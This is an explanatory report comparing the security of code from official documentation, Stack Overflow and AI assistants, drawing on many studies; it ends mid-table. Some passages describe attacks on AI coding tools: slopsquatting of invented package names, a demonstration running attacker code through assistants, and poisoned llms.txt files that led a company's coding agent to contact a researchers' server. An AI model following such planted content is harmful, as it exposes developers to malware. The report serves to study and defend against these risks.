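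The code that developers found elsewhere also seems to have affected their choices. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete encryption method, and nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. Nobody using M2Crypto chose a weak method, although its documentation had no code examples. When the researchers searched Google for help with encryption in each library, the first results for PyCrypto used DES, while those for M2Crypto used AES. This comparison was not part of the planned experiment, but it fits the idea that people adopted whatever method the first usable example contained.

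General security guides are an obvious place for better examples. In 2017, *Developers Need Support, Too*, by Acar, Stransky and colleagues, examined 19 online guides from companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft and from non-profit groups. Only five contained ready-to-use code, one had a tutorial, and none had exercises. Cryptography, secure networking, the use of privileges and the checking of user input each appeared in at least 14 guides, but logging, which helps a company work out what happened after an attack, appeared in only seven. One guide dated from 2003. The study did not test what developers wrote after reading the guides, but a developer who wanted an authoritative example to copy would often have had to look elsewhere.

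### When copying produces secure code

Studies of password storage provide the best evidence in favour of copying. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), 20 computer science students had eight hours to build the registration system for a university social network. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues extended this work to 40 students in total in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), mainly to test how the wording of a task affects the results. Half of the 40 used Spring, a framework with secure password storage available in a support library, and the other half had to add the hashing and salting themselves.

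All the secure password-storage solutions in the 2018 study came from students who had copied and pasted code, according to The Register (2019). Copying did not necessarily lead to a secure solution, though, and it may not explain the difference on its own. The students chose whether to copy, and those who looked for password-hashing code presumably already knew they needed it.

Developers who write their own code are limited by what they understand. The Register also describes a 2019 study of freelance programmers, 16 of whom submitted code copied from the internet. Many of the freelancers confused hashing, encryption and encoding. Some tried to protect passwords with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A programmer with that misunderstanding would do better to copy a good example than to write original code.

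These results are compatible with the harm found in the forum studies, because copied code inherits the quality of the example. A student searching for hashing code has better examples to choose from than a developer looking for a way round a certificate error. In the 2019 grading of forum answers, 29% of those on hashing were insecure, compared with 70% of those on HTTPS. The hashing figure probably understates the share of insecure answers on password storage, though, because the graders disallowed old hash functions for stored login details but did not require a salt or a slow function.

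The Python experiment suggests the same thing. Pasting code roughly tripled the odds that a solution worked. But when Acar and colleagues looked for factors that predicted whether working code was secure, pasting did not improve their model enough to be included. This would be expected if people pasted a mixture of safe and unsafe examples.

Developers often fail to notice when they have used an unsafe example. In 78 of 396 cases (about 20%) in the same experiment, participants said their working code was secure when it was not. These participants had no obvious reason to look for a better example.

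## How does an AI assistant's answer differ from a documentation page or a forum thread?

The developers in these experiments chose among existing pages. An AI assistant writes a new answer to each question, using patterns learned from the same kinds of pages and whatever the developer has typed or pasted in. This should remove some of the difficulties people had with documentation and forums, but it adds new risks.

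### How an assistant produces an answer

A company first trains a language model on a huge amount of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, most of the text comes from the web, with additions such as code repositories and digitised books.

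The text used to train AI assistants includes forum posts and documentation. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that The Pile, an early public training set, contains material from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) describes downloading 60.5 million posts from Stack Overflow and a sister site. Anthropic's summary of the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists technical documentation among the material from the web. Companies decide how much to reveal about their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular thread was included.

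A model mostly retains statistical patterns from its training text, and text that appears often has more influence than text that appears once. It can memorise some passages, but it doesn't look up stored pages. Code that accepts every certificate is common on the web, so a model has presumably learned it along with the safe fixes. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers, which may make it more likely to give the safe fix.

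When a developer asks a question, the assistant's software combines it with the earlier conversation and the company's instructions, which users don't normally see. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Any code or error message the developer pasted in affects these probabilities, so the answer can use the developer's function names and address that error.

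Many current products also send queries to a search engine and add text from the results to the model's input. Coding assistants can also read files in the developer's project. The company's instructions affect when the model fetches information. For example, Simon Willison quotes an instruction for Claude Opus 5 to check for newer information on a recent news event when it can search.

### Why the same question can get different advice

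An AI assistant usually picks each token partly at random, favouring more likely ones. One different token near the start can change the rest of the answer, for example whether it suggests an exception for one named server or a trust manager that accepts everything. According to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), the first systematic study of this effect found that ChatGPT's code varied in correctness, style and complexity when researchers repeated the same request. Companies can turn the randomness down, but some variation remains even at low settings, according to *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025).

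Answers can also differ for reasons other than chance. Two developers with the same problem may word it differently, with one asking "How do I get rid of this error?" and the other "How do I connect safely?" Search results change, and users may not notice when companies replace models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) requested DeepSeek V3.2 during one week of tests in April and found that some responses carried a later model's identifier.

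Two colleagues who open the same documentation page read the same advice, but two who ask an AI assistant the same question can get different answers, even if the assistant's average performance is steady. In five runs of a security benchmark described in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), DeepSeek-V3's overall security rate varied by at most 0.38%. Suppose a model answers each question safely 90% of the time. It would score roughly 90% on every run of a large benchmark, but if two colleagues each asked it the same question once, there would be an 18% chance that one got a safe answer and the other an unsafe one.

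### What the developer can see

The table compares typical examples of each source. Individual pages and products vary.

| Feature | Official documentation | Forum thread | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the user's code | General examples | Another person's problem, sometimes a very similar one | Written around the code and error the user supplies |
| Working examples | Sometimes missing | Common | Available on request |
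| Explanation | Fixed text | Varies, with some discussion in comments | Can answer follow-up questions |
| Dates and versions | Usually states the version it covers | Every post has a date | Knowledge ends at a cutoff date, unless it searches |
| Authorship | The maker of the library or platform | Users with names and reputations | No individual author |
| Visible disagreement | Rare | Votes, comments, edits and rival answers | Usually one answer |
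| Links for checking | Links to related pages | Common | Common with web search, otherwise often missing |

Trials that give developers an assistant test all these features at once, so they can show whether the assistant helped but not which feature was responsible. For most of the features, the evidence either comes from research on forums and documentation or doesn't exist.

An assistant's biggest advantage is probably that it can fit its answer to the developer's own code. This should prevent some of the failures in the Android experiment, where people often understood the safe solution but couldn't write it. It could also make things worse if the request itself is unsafe, because the code that best fits "make this certificate error go away" is code that removes the check. Some answers also only appear to fit. One of the 15 professional developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive*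 (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) described assistants confidently referring to things that did not exist in the project's code.

Working examples should also help if they are safe. The experiments that gave forum and search users safer examples had mixed results.

An assistant's explanations could prevent mistakes like the fixed salts in the Python experiment, but only if the developer thinks to ask or the assistant raises the subject. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes 102 conversations with ChatGPT in which security came up. ChatGPT mentioned it first in 69 of them, but 42 of those mentions were broad and only 24 were specific. A general reminder to "follow security best practices" would not tell a developer that the salt needs changing. These figures also leave out conversations in which security should have come up but didn't.

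People may not learn much from a good explanation. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research everyday topics, such as growing vegetables. The ChatGPT users gained shallower knowledge, and in some of the tests both groups had the same facts available. The participants were not developers working on security problems.

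AI assistants' answers lack the named authors and votes of forum posts, but this matters less than developers tend to think. *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong* (Li, Mynatt and colleagues, 2023) quotes a Reddit user who preferred "an answer with 50 upvotes on SO, which you \_know\_ is correct". For security, that confidence is misplaced, because neither votes nor reputation reliably indicated safe code in the 2019 grading of forum answers. Knowing that a page comes from the library's maker is more useful, although official examples can be unsafe too.

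Comments and rival answers on a forum can show a reader that experts disagree, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer in a confident tone. According to Bappy and colleagues' review of earlier work, people relied less uncritically on a language model when they saw it give several inconsistent answers. Asking the same question twice might therefore be a useful check, although that experiment was not about secure coding. Forums also offer limited protection, since even the worst snippets rarely carried a warning.

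Links should help security if developers follow them, but the Android participants had little time to do so. No one seems to have tested whether developers are any more likely to open the links in an AI answer.

### Package names that do not exist

Most programs use packages, which are libraries that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes suggest a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can register that name and upload malicious code under it, and the next developer who follows the same suggestion will install that code. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

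Churilov published the latest measurements of how often models invent package names in November 2026. He gave five models almost 40,000 prompts each, half of them based on real Stack Overflow questions, and checked the package names in the answers against the live registries. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the smallest share of the packages it mentioned, at 3.6%, and GPT-5.4-mini the largest, at 5.0%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. In a 2024 test with the same prompts, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. The best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the improvement came mostly from open models catching up. The test did not cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

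The risk per answer ranged from about one in 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to one in 47 for GPT-5.4-mini, although GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The risk was lower for the real Stack Overflow questions than for questions written by a language model.

An attacker benefits most from invented names that come up repeatedly. According to *WildCode Revisited* (2025), newer models mostly invent one-off names, which are hard to exploit. Churilov's results partly support this. He found 2,282 different invented names, but all five models produced the same 104 of them, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach customers of several companies.

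Few of these names have led to attacks so far. Only 25 of the 2,282 (about 1%) were on a registry six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers exploited invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

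Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't catch names that belong to a different package. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and gets the name "tabula" instead of "tabula-py". "Tabula" is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Churilov's rates leave out these mistakes because he counted a name as invented only if no package with that name existed at the time. Such mistakes may be common, at least with weaker models. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the wrong names from small models running on a developer's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages.

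### Old versions of real packages

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the cutoff is January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without web search, neither model's answers can reflect flaws discovered after its cutoff.

A model's training cutoff explains only a small part of why it recommends library versions with known flaws. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten language models solve 1,000 Python problems from Stack Overflow and state which version of each library to use. They checked the versions against Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known flaws. When a model gave versions, at least one had a known flaw in 37% to 56% of tasks. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's cutoff.

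The versions were typically 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff, and models from different companies tended to choose the same ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A version that has been out for years appears in far more tutorials and forum posts than last month's release.

Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying suitable versions from an outside source greatly reduced the number of known flaws. Python's installer normally fetches the newest release when the developer doesn't specify a version, so an answer that omits the version can be safer. The percentages somewhat overstate the immediate danger, because a program may never use the faulty part of a library.

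Forum answers also go out of date, and people may never correct them. But a reader can see that a post dates from 2014, while an assistant can include code from 2014 in an answer that looks new.

### What developers disclose when they ask

Developers have to give an assistant some of their code to get an answer that fits it. *Google it or ask ChatGPT?* (2026) describes a University of Haifa experiment in which 36 developers worked on coding tasks, with one group using ChatGPT and the other using web search, which included Google and simulated Stack Overflow queries. The ChatGPT group shared data at a higher rate. From interviews and the experiment, the researchers identified three influences on what people shared: their personal perceptions, external constraints and the technology's features.

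This is close to a source-only comparison, but it measured disclosure, not the security of the code. Sharing more data doesn't necessarily mean that more of it leaks. A forum post is visible to everyone, so a developer has an obvious reason to remove client names and passwords first. A chat feels private, but the text goes to another company, which may store it or use it for training, depending on the terms. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK* that GitHub Copilot can also send sensitive queries to outside services such as Bing. Reading documentation reveals little more than which pages the developer opened.

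One of Bappy and colleagues' interviewees said that senior managers had at first discouraged outside AI tools because they feared leaks of proprietary information. Another advised keeping client details, security keys and system designs out of prompts.

If private code ends up in training data, a model could reproduce it for someone else. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) tested the open OLMo models and found that this rarely happened unintentionally. Private code may be more likely to leak through a stolen chat history or a careless employee at the AI company.

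### Why developers choose a chatbot or a forum

Li and colleagues collected 1,758 Reddit posts from ChatGPT's first five months and analysed the 100 most popular and 100 random ones in detail. Users liked that ChatGPT answered within seconds, compared with an average wait of about 11 minutes on Stack Overflow in earlier research. They also liked being able to ask follow-up, repeated or basic questions without anyone being rude. One user compared it to "an infinitely patient college professor". Their main complaints were that it invented libraries and commands, gave different answers to the same question, and had no votes or reliable links they could use to check its answers.

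Almost 60% of the posts came from two Reddit communities devoted to ChatGPT, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. ChatGPT has also changed a lot since early 2023, when it had no information from after 2021. The complaint about missing links applies much less to an assistant with web search.

More recent interviews by Bappy and colleagues suggest that convenience still matters most. Their participants used to piece together answers from Stack Overflow, documentation, videos and blogs, but now mostly asked an AI assistant. One participant still used Google first for simple problems and turned to AI for planning or unfamiliar libraries, whereas many of the Reddit users found ChatGPT most useful for simple questions.

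Speed and patience are good reasons to prefer an assistant, but they reveal nothing about whether its code is safe.

### When the assistant reads the documentation

An assistant that can search the web is harder to treat as a separate source. Suppose a developer asks about the certificate error, and the assistant finds the official Android page and adapts its safe example. The security knowledge then comes from the documentation. If the search had turned up an old forum thread instead, the assistant might have passed on an unsafe snippet. Researchers who recorded only that the developer "used AI" could not tell these two cases apart.

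Turning off search would prevent the assistant from retrieving new pages during the experiment, but it would not fully separate the sources, because the model was trained on documentation and forums.

Looking things up seems to make an assistant's answers more reliable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that adding retrieved information to the input cut invented Python packages from 24.7% of suggestions to 11.5%. Churilov did not test assistants that look things up, so his rates may be too high for products that do.

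The benefit of an AI assistant's answer depends on what the assistant reads, and even official pages can mislead it. Many companies now publish files called llms.txt that summarise their documentation for AI tools. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), some of these files pointed to package names nobody had registered. Researchers registered one, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server.

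## Are AI answers to security questions more accurate than forum answers?

Researchers have given AI assistants questions that people had already asked on Stack Overflow and graded both sets of answers. These tests don't measure how developers affect the result, which would require trials with developers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, gave answers about as secure as the forum's, and neither source did well. Newer models are much better at finding flaws when asked to, but no one seems to have repeated the comparison with a model from 2026.

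### The same Java questions, answered twice

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Just another copy and paste?* They used forum answers on Java security that Chen, Fischer and colleagues had graded in 2019. They gave the original questions to GPT-3.5 and asked for code that compiles, without mentioning security. Then they ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on both sets of code.

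CodeQL could check only complete programs, and most forum snippets are fragments. The team collected 3,739 snippets and ended up with 108 pairs from 87 questions.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Stack Overflow | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 248 | 302 | 0.02 |
| Vulnerabilities, ignoring repeats within a snippet | 158 | 183 | 0.18 |
| Snippets with at least one | 87 of 108 | 83 of 108 | 0.76 |
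| Types of weakness (CWE numbers) | 19 | 22 | not tested |

People quote the top row, usually as "20% fewer vulnerabilities". The paper gets 20% by dividing the difference between the two totals by their average. As a share of the forum's total, the reduction is 18%.

Only the top row shows a statistically significant difference, and its test wrongly treats vulnerabilities as independent when they cluster within snippets. One forum snippet contained 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.25). A developer who copied a random snippet from either source would have had about a four in five chance of copying code that CodeQL flagged.

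Code from ChatGPT and code from the forum had mostly different vulnerabilities, with only about a quarter of the 274 distinct ones appearing in both. ChatGPT's code had fewer cases of weak encryption and hashing (95 against 122) and never misused the starting value of a random number generator, which the forum code did 16 times. But it had more cases of passwords or keys written directly into the program (36 against 20), and it had eight infinite loops. Improper certificate validation was about equally common, with 13 cases in ChatGPT's code and 12 in the forum code.

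The paper's text is worth checking against its tables because it reverses the results in two places. One sentence in the conclusion states that ChatGPT produced more vulnerabilities than Stack Overflow, when it produced fewer. The advice to developers also swaps the two sources, warning of hard-coded passwords in forum answers and misused random numbers in AI code.

The forum answers date from 2008 to 2017, while the model is from June 2023. Some of the weak algorithms in the forum answers may have been acceptable at the time. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of what a developer would find by searching the archive, but a poor test of whether experts or AI know more about security.

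### What a scanner count can and cannot show

A scanner applies the same rules to both sources, so it's useful for comparing how often each one makes a known type of mistake. The total number of flagged problems is harder to interpret. Hamer and colleagues used 234 checks that cover code quality as well as security, and 13 of the "vulnerabilities" in each group were dead code, meaning instructions that never run. Dead code is of little use to an attacker, but each instance adds as much to the total as code that accepts any certificate.

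The number of weakness types is also inflated because CodeQL gives some findings two CWE numbers. Each source's count for "risky cryptographic algorithm" equals its count for "weak hash" because the same checks produce both.

Scanners raise false alarms too. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) ran several scanners on 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. The scanners flagged 114 files, and manual review confirmed a vulnerability in only 48, or 2% of all the snippets. By comparison, CodeQL flagged 81% of the ChatGPT snippets in the Java study. Much of this gap must come from the choice of questions and the strictness of the rules, so neither figure is a general rate for AI-written code.

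Scanners also miss some flaws. CryptoGuard, which looks for misuse of Java's encryption functions, found only 49% of the known misuses in one standard test set, according to *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024).

A scanner also doesn't check whether the code does its job. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) examined three methods for making language models write safer code. CodeQL rated 98.5% of the output from one method, PromSec, as secure, but only 13.3% was both secure and working, and 60% didn't run properly. Broken code can get a good rating because it has few vulnerabilities. The Java comparison reduced this problem by keeping only code that compiled, but code can compile without answering the question.

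### When people judge the answers

Human graders can consider whether an answer solves the problem. *Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow* (Delile, Radel and colleagues, 2023) paired forum answers with GPT-3.5 answers to 82 questions about privacy, such as how to ask users for consent. The forum answer was the one the asker had accepted or, if there was none, the one with the most votes. Three people with privacy expertise compared each pair without being told which answer came from GPT-3.5.

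In Delile and colleagues' study, graders compared ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers to 82 questions. They judged that the two answers agreed on 46 questions. On the other 36, they preferred the forum answer 15 times and ChatGPT's 12 times, with nine undecided. Delile and colleagues added the 46 agreements to both scores, giving Stack Overflow 61 out of 82 (74%) and ChatGPT 58 (71%). These percentages are often reported as accuracy, but both sources got credit whenever their answers agreed, even if both were wrong.

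The difference is only three questions, which is well within chance. The graders also often disagreed, and they could probably guess which answers came from ChatGPT, since its answers averaged 289 words and the forum's averaged 93. The result is best read as a tie on privacy questions, which don't always involve code that an attacker could exploit.

ChatGPT seems to have done worse in a similar study on Android permissions. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025) describes the study, in which Oishwee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each of 1,008 forum questions three times. About 31% of the answers had the same meaning as the accepted forum answer, and another 23% shared its ideas but didn't give a suitable solution. The remaining answers weren't necessarily wrong, because a problem can have several solutions and accepted answers can be mistaken.

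The best-known figure on ChatGPT's accuracy comes from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), which graded GPT-3.5's answers to 517 general programming questions and found incorrect information in 52%. The study checked these answers against the accepted forum answer and other sources, including official documentation, but didn't measure an error rate for the forum answers. It therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT made more errors than the forum, although people often cite it for that. The study also wasn't about security.

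The most common error, found in 54% of ChatGPT's incorrect answers, was misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT also made errors more often on unpopular questions (58%) than on popular ones (45%), and more often on questions posted after its release (58%) than on older ones (47%). Developers with an unusual or recent security problem should therefore have expected less accurate answers from ChatGPT, and they may find little on the forum either.

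Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge pairs of answers. The participants could search the web and run the code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time, and familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. When interviewers asked why they had missed the errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations.

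Participants preferred the human answer in 65% of the comparisons. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, though this is less alarming given that ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly. Still, participants had been told to look for errors and had tools to check the code. Security flaws such as a missing salt or certificate check would have been harder to notice.

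### Encryption questions, with and without the word "secure"

Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, tested the effect of asking for security. They chose 100 Stack Overflow threads about encrypting data in Java, each with an accepted answer and at least one violation of the team's security rules, such as a key written into the code or the weak ECB mode.

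GPT-3.5 first received the questions as written. In 67 cases its answer solved the problem about as well as the accepted one, but only three answers were free of violations. GPT-3.5 copied almost every flaw from the asker's code into its reply, which is the drawback of fitting an answer to the user's program.

When the researchers asked for a "secure" solution, 42 answers were free of violations. They then asked about the security of each remaining bad line, which fixed another 26. Telling ChatGPT to make sure every line was secure didn't help. A developer would therefore have needed to know which line to ask about, and a developer who knows that needs much less help.

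Most of the last 32 failures involved CBC, an encryption mode that hides data but doesn't detect tampering. The researchers count it as a violation because it is risky between an app and a server, though it can be acceptable elsewhere. The choice of rules greatly affects the number of violations. In a larger sample of 400 forum threads, 327 broke at least one rule, but the number falls to 180 if we leave out CBC and constants that may have been only for demonstration.

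Accepted human answers rarely addressed security risks either. Of the 209 threads in that sample with both an accepted answer and a violation, 17 (8%) had an accepted answer that warned about a risk or fixed it. The figure for ChatGPT was 3% when nobody mentioned security, but its answers counted only if they contained no violations.

ChatGPT may have had the advantage on questions that raised security. Seventeen of the 400 threads asked about it directly, and only two of those had an accepted answer with no violations. When asked for a secure solution, ChatGPT avoided violations in 42 out of 100 cases. Seventeen threads are too few for a firm conclusion, and the questions were different, but this is some of the best evidence in favour of the assistant from that period.

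Mousavi and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4, in September 2023. They wrote 48 Java tasks that called for security functions and collected 30 answers to each. About 70% of the programs that were valid and used the right functions contained API misuse. For tasks on fingerprint login, most valid programs relied on functions that Android had withdrawn in 2018.

They had no forum group, but some of their topics match those in the 2019 grading of Stack Overflow answers, which also concerned Java.

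| Topic | Forum answers graded insecure (2019) | GPT-4 programs with API misuse (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS connections | 70% | 85% |
| Random numbers | 48% | 3% |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 100% in the basic tasks |
| Hashing | 29% | 19% |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 24% |

The tasks and grading rules differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. The larger gaps suggest the better source depended on the topic. GPT-4 was good at random numbers but very bad at basic encryption, partly because it often kept ECB mode, the default in Java's library. On certificate validation, every program that used the right functions misused them, and most performed no checks.

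GPT-4 also misused Java's main encryption library about as often as published code does. It did so in 62% of cases, while an earlier survey of more than 2,000 open-source projects found misuse in 64%. Similar rates are what one would expect if GPT-4 had learned from such projects, but they don't prove that it did.

### Who warns about a flaw that nobody mentioned?

The code in a developer's question often contains a vulnerability unrelated to the problem they want solved. A good adviser would point it out. *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, by Sajadi and colleagues, gives the example of someone whose program added stray characters to web addresses. Their code also contained "verify=False", which switches off certificate checking. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled certificate checking.

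Sajadi and colleagues gave these models 300 forum questions with vulnerable Python or JavaScript code. In half of the threads, a forum user had pointed out a security problem. In the other half, nobody had, and the researchers rewrote that code so the models would be less likely to recognise it from training.

| Model | Warned, where a forum user had also warned | Warned, where no forum user had |
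|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

The researchers suggest that the models did better on the first set because those threads were in their training data. Another possible reason is that forum users notice the more obvious flaws, which would also be easier for a model to find. The rewriting may also have made the second set harder, because it added useless code and replaced meaningful names.

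The study can't show whether people or models warn more often, because the researchers chose the threads so that people had warned in all of one half and none of the other. Two other studies give a rough idea of how often people warn. In the 2019 grading, 7 of the 32 forum snippets that bypassed certificate errors (22%) came with a warning. In the encryption study, 8% of accepted answers to flawed threads included a warning or fix. On these figures, the models of 2024 were probably no worse than forum users at volunteering a warning, but both usually failed to give one.

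When the models did warn users, they explained the cause of the problem in 91% to 95% of their warnings, compared with 82% for forum users, who often left only a short comment. The opposite may be true of general programming answers. Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 answers and found that the human answers expressed risk more often.

A short request made a difference here as well. Sajadi and colleagues took 50 questions on which no model had warned and added "Address security vulnerabilities" to the end. GPT-4 then warned about 19 of the 25 questions in the first set but only six of the 25 in the second. Adding CodeQL's description of the flaw raised these counts to 24 and 20. But in four of those 50 answers, GPT-4 dealt with the security issue and ignored the user's question.

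*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models, notes that AI answers lack the peer review that forum posts gather over time. This may matter little for encryption code, because Firouzi and Ghafari found that neither a high reputation nor a cryptography badge was a good sign that a user's accepted answers were secure. Their finding agrees with the 2019 results.

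### How much have newer models improved?

The models in all these comparisons are now obsolete. The clearest evidence of progress since then comes from asking models to review code. *A Qualitative Study on Using ChatGPT for Software Security* (Kholoosi, Babar and Croft, 2024) tested GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 on 70 vulnerable functions from real projects and found that its replies were largely generic security information.

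Belozerov and colleagues got better results with later models. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities (56%). In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 44 to 46 of 56, or about 80%, and repaired nearly all they found. The second test used a larger set, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably real. The researchers had found the vulnerabilities with scanners and confirmed them by hand, so the results don't show how well the models would do on vulnerabilities that scanners miss.

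Finding a flaw on request is easier than answering securely in the first place. Researchers now measure how securely assistants answer with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic tests. The better ones report the functional-and-secure rate. The table shows results published in 2026, with and without help on security. Lower numbers are better in the first three rows, and higher numbers are better in the rest.

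| Test | Model | Measure | Plain request | With security help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Broken by Default* (2026) | GPT-4o | Vulnerable code | 66% | 58% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vulnerable code | 60% | 60% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Vulnerable code | 68% | 70% |
| *RealSec-bench* (2026) | GPT-4.1 | Working and secure | 7% | 10% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | Working and secure | 5% | 9% |
| *SEEK* (2026) | Gemma 4-31B | Working and secure | 65% | 77% |

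*Broken by Default* gave models a general instruction to follow good security practice, which cut the average share of vulnerable code across five models only from 64.8% to 60.8%. GPT-4o was tested on 50 prompts, so its improvement amounts to four programs. *RealSec-bench* instead supplied security guidelines for tasks in real software projects. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 105 tasks. If that is the number, GPT-4.1 gained three tasks and DeepSeek-V3 gained four. The average across all the models did not improve significantly.

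Asking for secure code can also stop the code from working. With the guidelines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of working solutions on RealSec-bench fell from 16% to 10%. *SecPI* (2026) reports smaller losses for two OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3, whose scores on a general coding test fell by 4.1% and 6.2% when the prompt asked for secure code. These losses aren't inevitable, though. In tests for the survey *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (2026), one security prompt helped mainly with code that already worked but was insecure.

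The gap between 7% on one benchmark and 65% on another is due more to differences between the tasks than between the models. *RealSec-bench* requires code that fits into an existing project, while the tasks used for *SEEK* are smaller and more self-contained. A typical forum question is closer to the *SEEK* tasks.

None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models are much better at programming in general, but their answers may not be much more secure. In *HardSecBench* (2026), which tested code for computer hardware, security scores were only weakly related to general coding ability. None of the 2026 benchmarks graded forum answers to the same tasks, so they can't show whether current assistants have overtaken Stack Overflow. The assistants may well have, since the models have improved while the forum's answers have changed little, but that is a guess.

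### Few tests involve official documentation

Studies that grade AI answers against official documentation seem to be rare, partly because the two are harder to compare than AI and forum answers. A forum thread contains both a question and an answer, so a researcher can give the question to a model and compare the replies. A documentation page doesn't answer a particular question, so the researcher has to decide which page, or which part of it, counts as the answer.

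The accuracy of the page may not be the main issue either. In the Android experiment, the documentation would have scored perfectly if only its text had been judged, but participants who used it failed most of their tasks.

Researchers have also tested giving models security information along with the question. *SEEK*, the most encouraging example, retrieves security knowledge relevant to the task from an organised database and adds it to the prompt. All five models tested produced code that was both working and secure more often, with little drop in how often the code worked. The baseline prompts didn't mention security, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder to consider security rather than from the information itself. But general security instructions had weak results elsewhere, which suggests that specific information does matter.

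*Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (2026) describes a system that uses forum posts to revise a model's code. After the model writes some code, the system searches Stack Overflow for answers and comments about security problems in similar code, then prompts the model to revise its work. The system treats these discussions as hints about what could be wrong and leaves the model to judge them, without assuming that highly voted posts are right.

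## Do developers write more vulnerabilities with an AI assistant than with the web alone?

In one well-known trial, developers with an AI assistant and the web wrote less secure code than developers with the web alone. In four other trials, the difference was too small or too uncertain to tell which group's code was more secure. The newest model named in these trials is GPT-4o, from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

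In all five studies, everyone could search the web, read documentation and visit Stack Overflow, and the AI assistant was added to those sources. The results therefore don't show whether an assistant is better or worse than any one of them.

The trials include what developers do with a model's answers, which tests of the answers alone leave out. According to *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), a blog post looking back on one of the five trials, developers edit, reject and rewrite suggestions, so many of a model's bugs never reach the finished program. Developers also add bugs of their own.

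### Less secure code with Codex on short security tasks

The clearest sign of harm comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They recruited 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates and the rest graduate students and professional programmers. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant and 14 to work without one. The assistant ran on code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. Participants typed requests in a separate panel and copied the results into their code.

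Participants had two hours to solve problems that the researchers told them were "security-related". The table lists the five tasks that counted toward the results and the share of each group whose answer the graders rated fully secure.

| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
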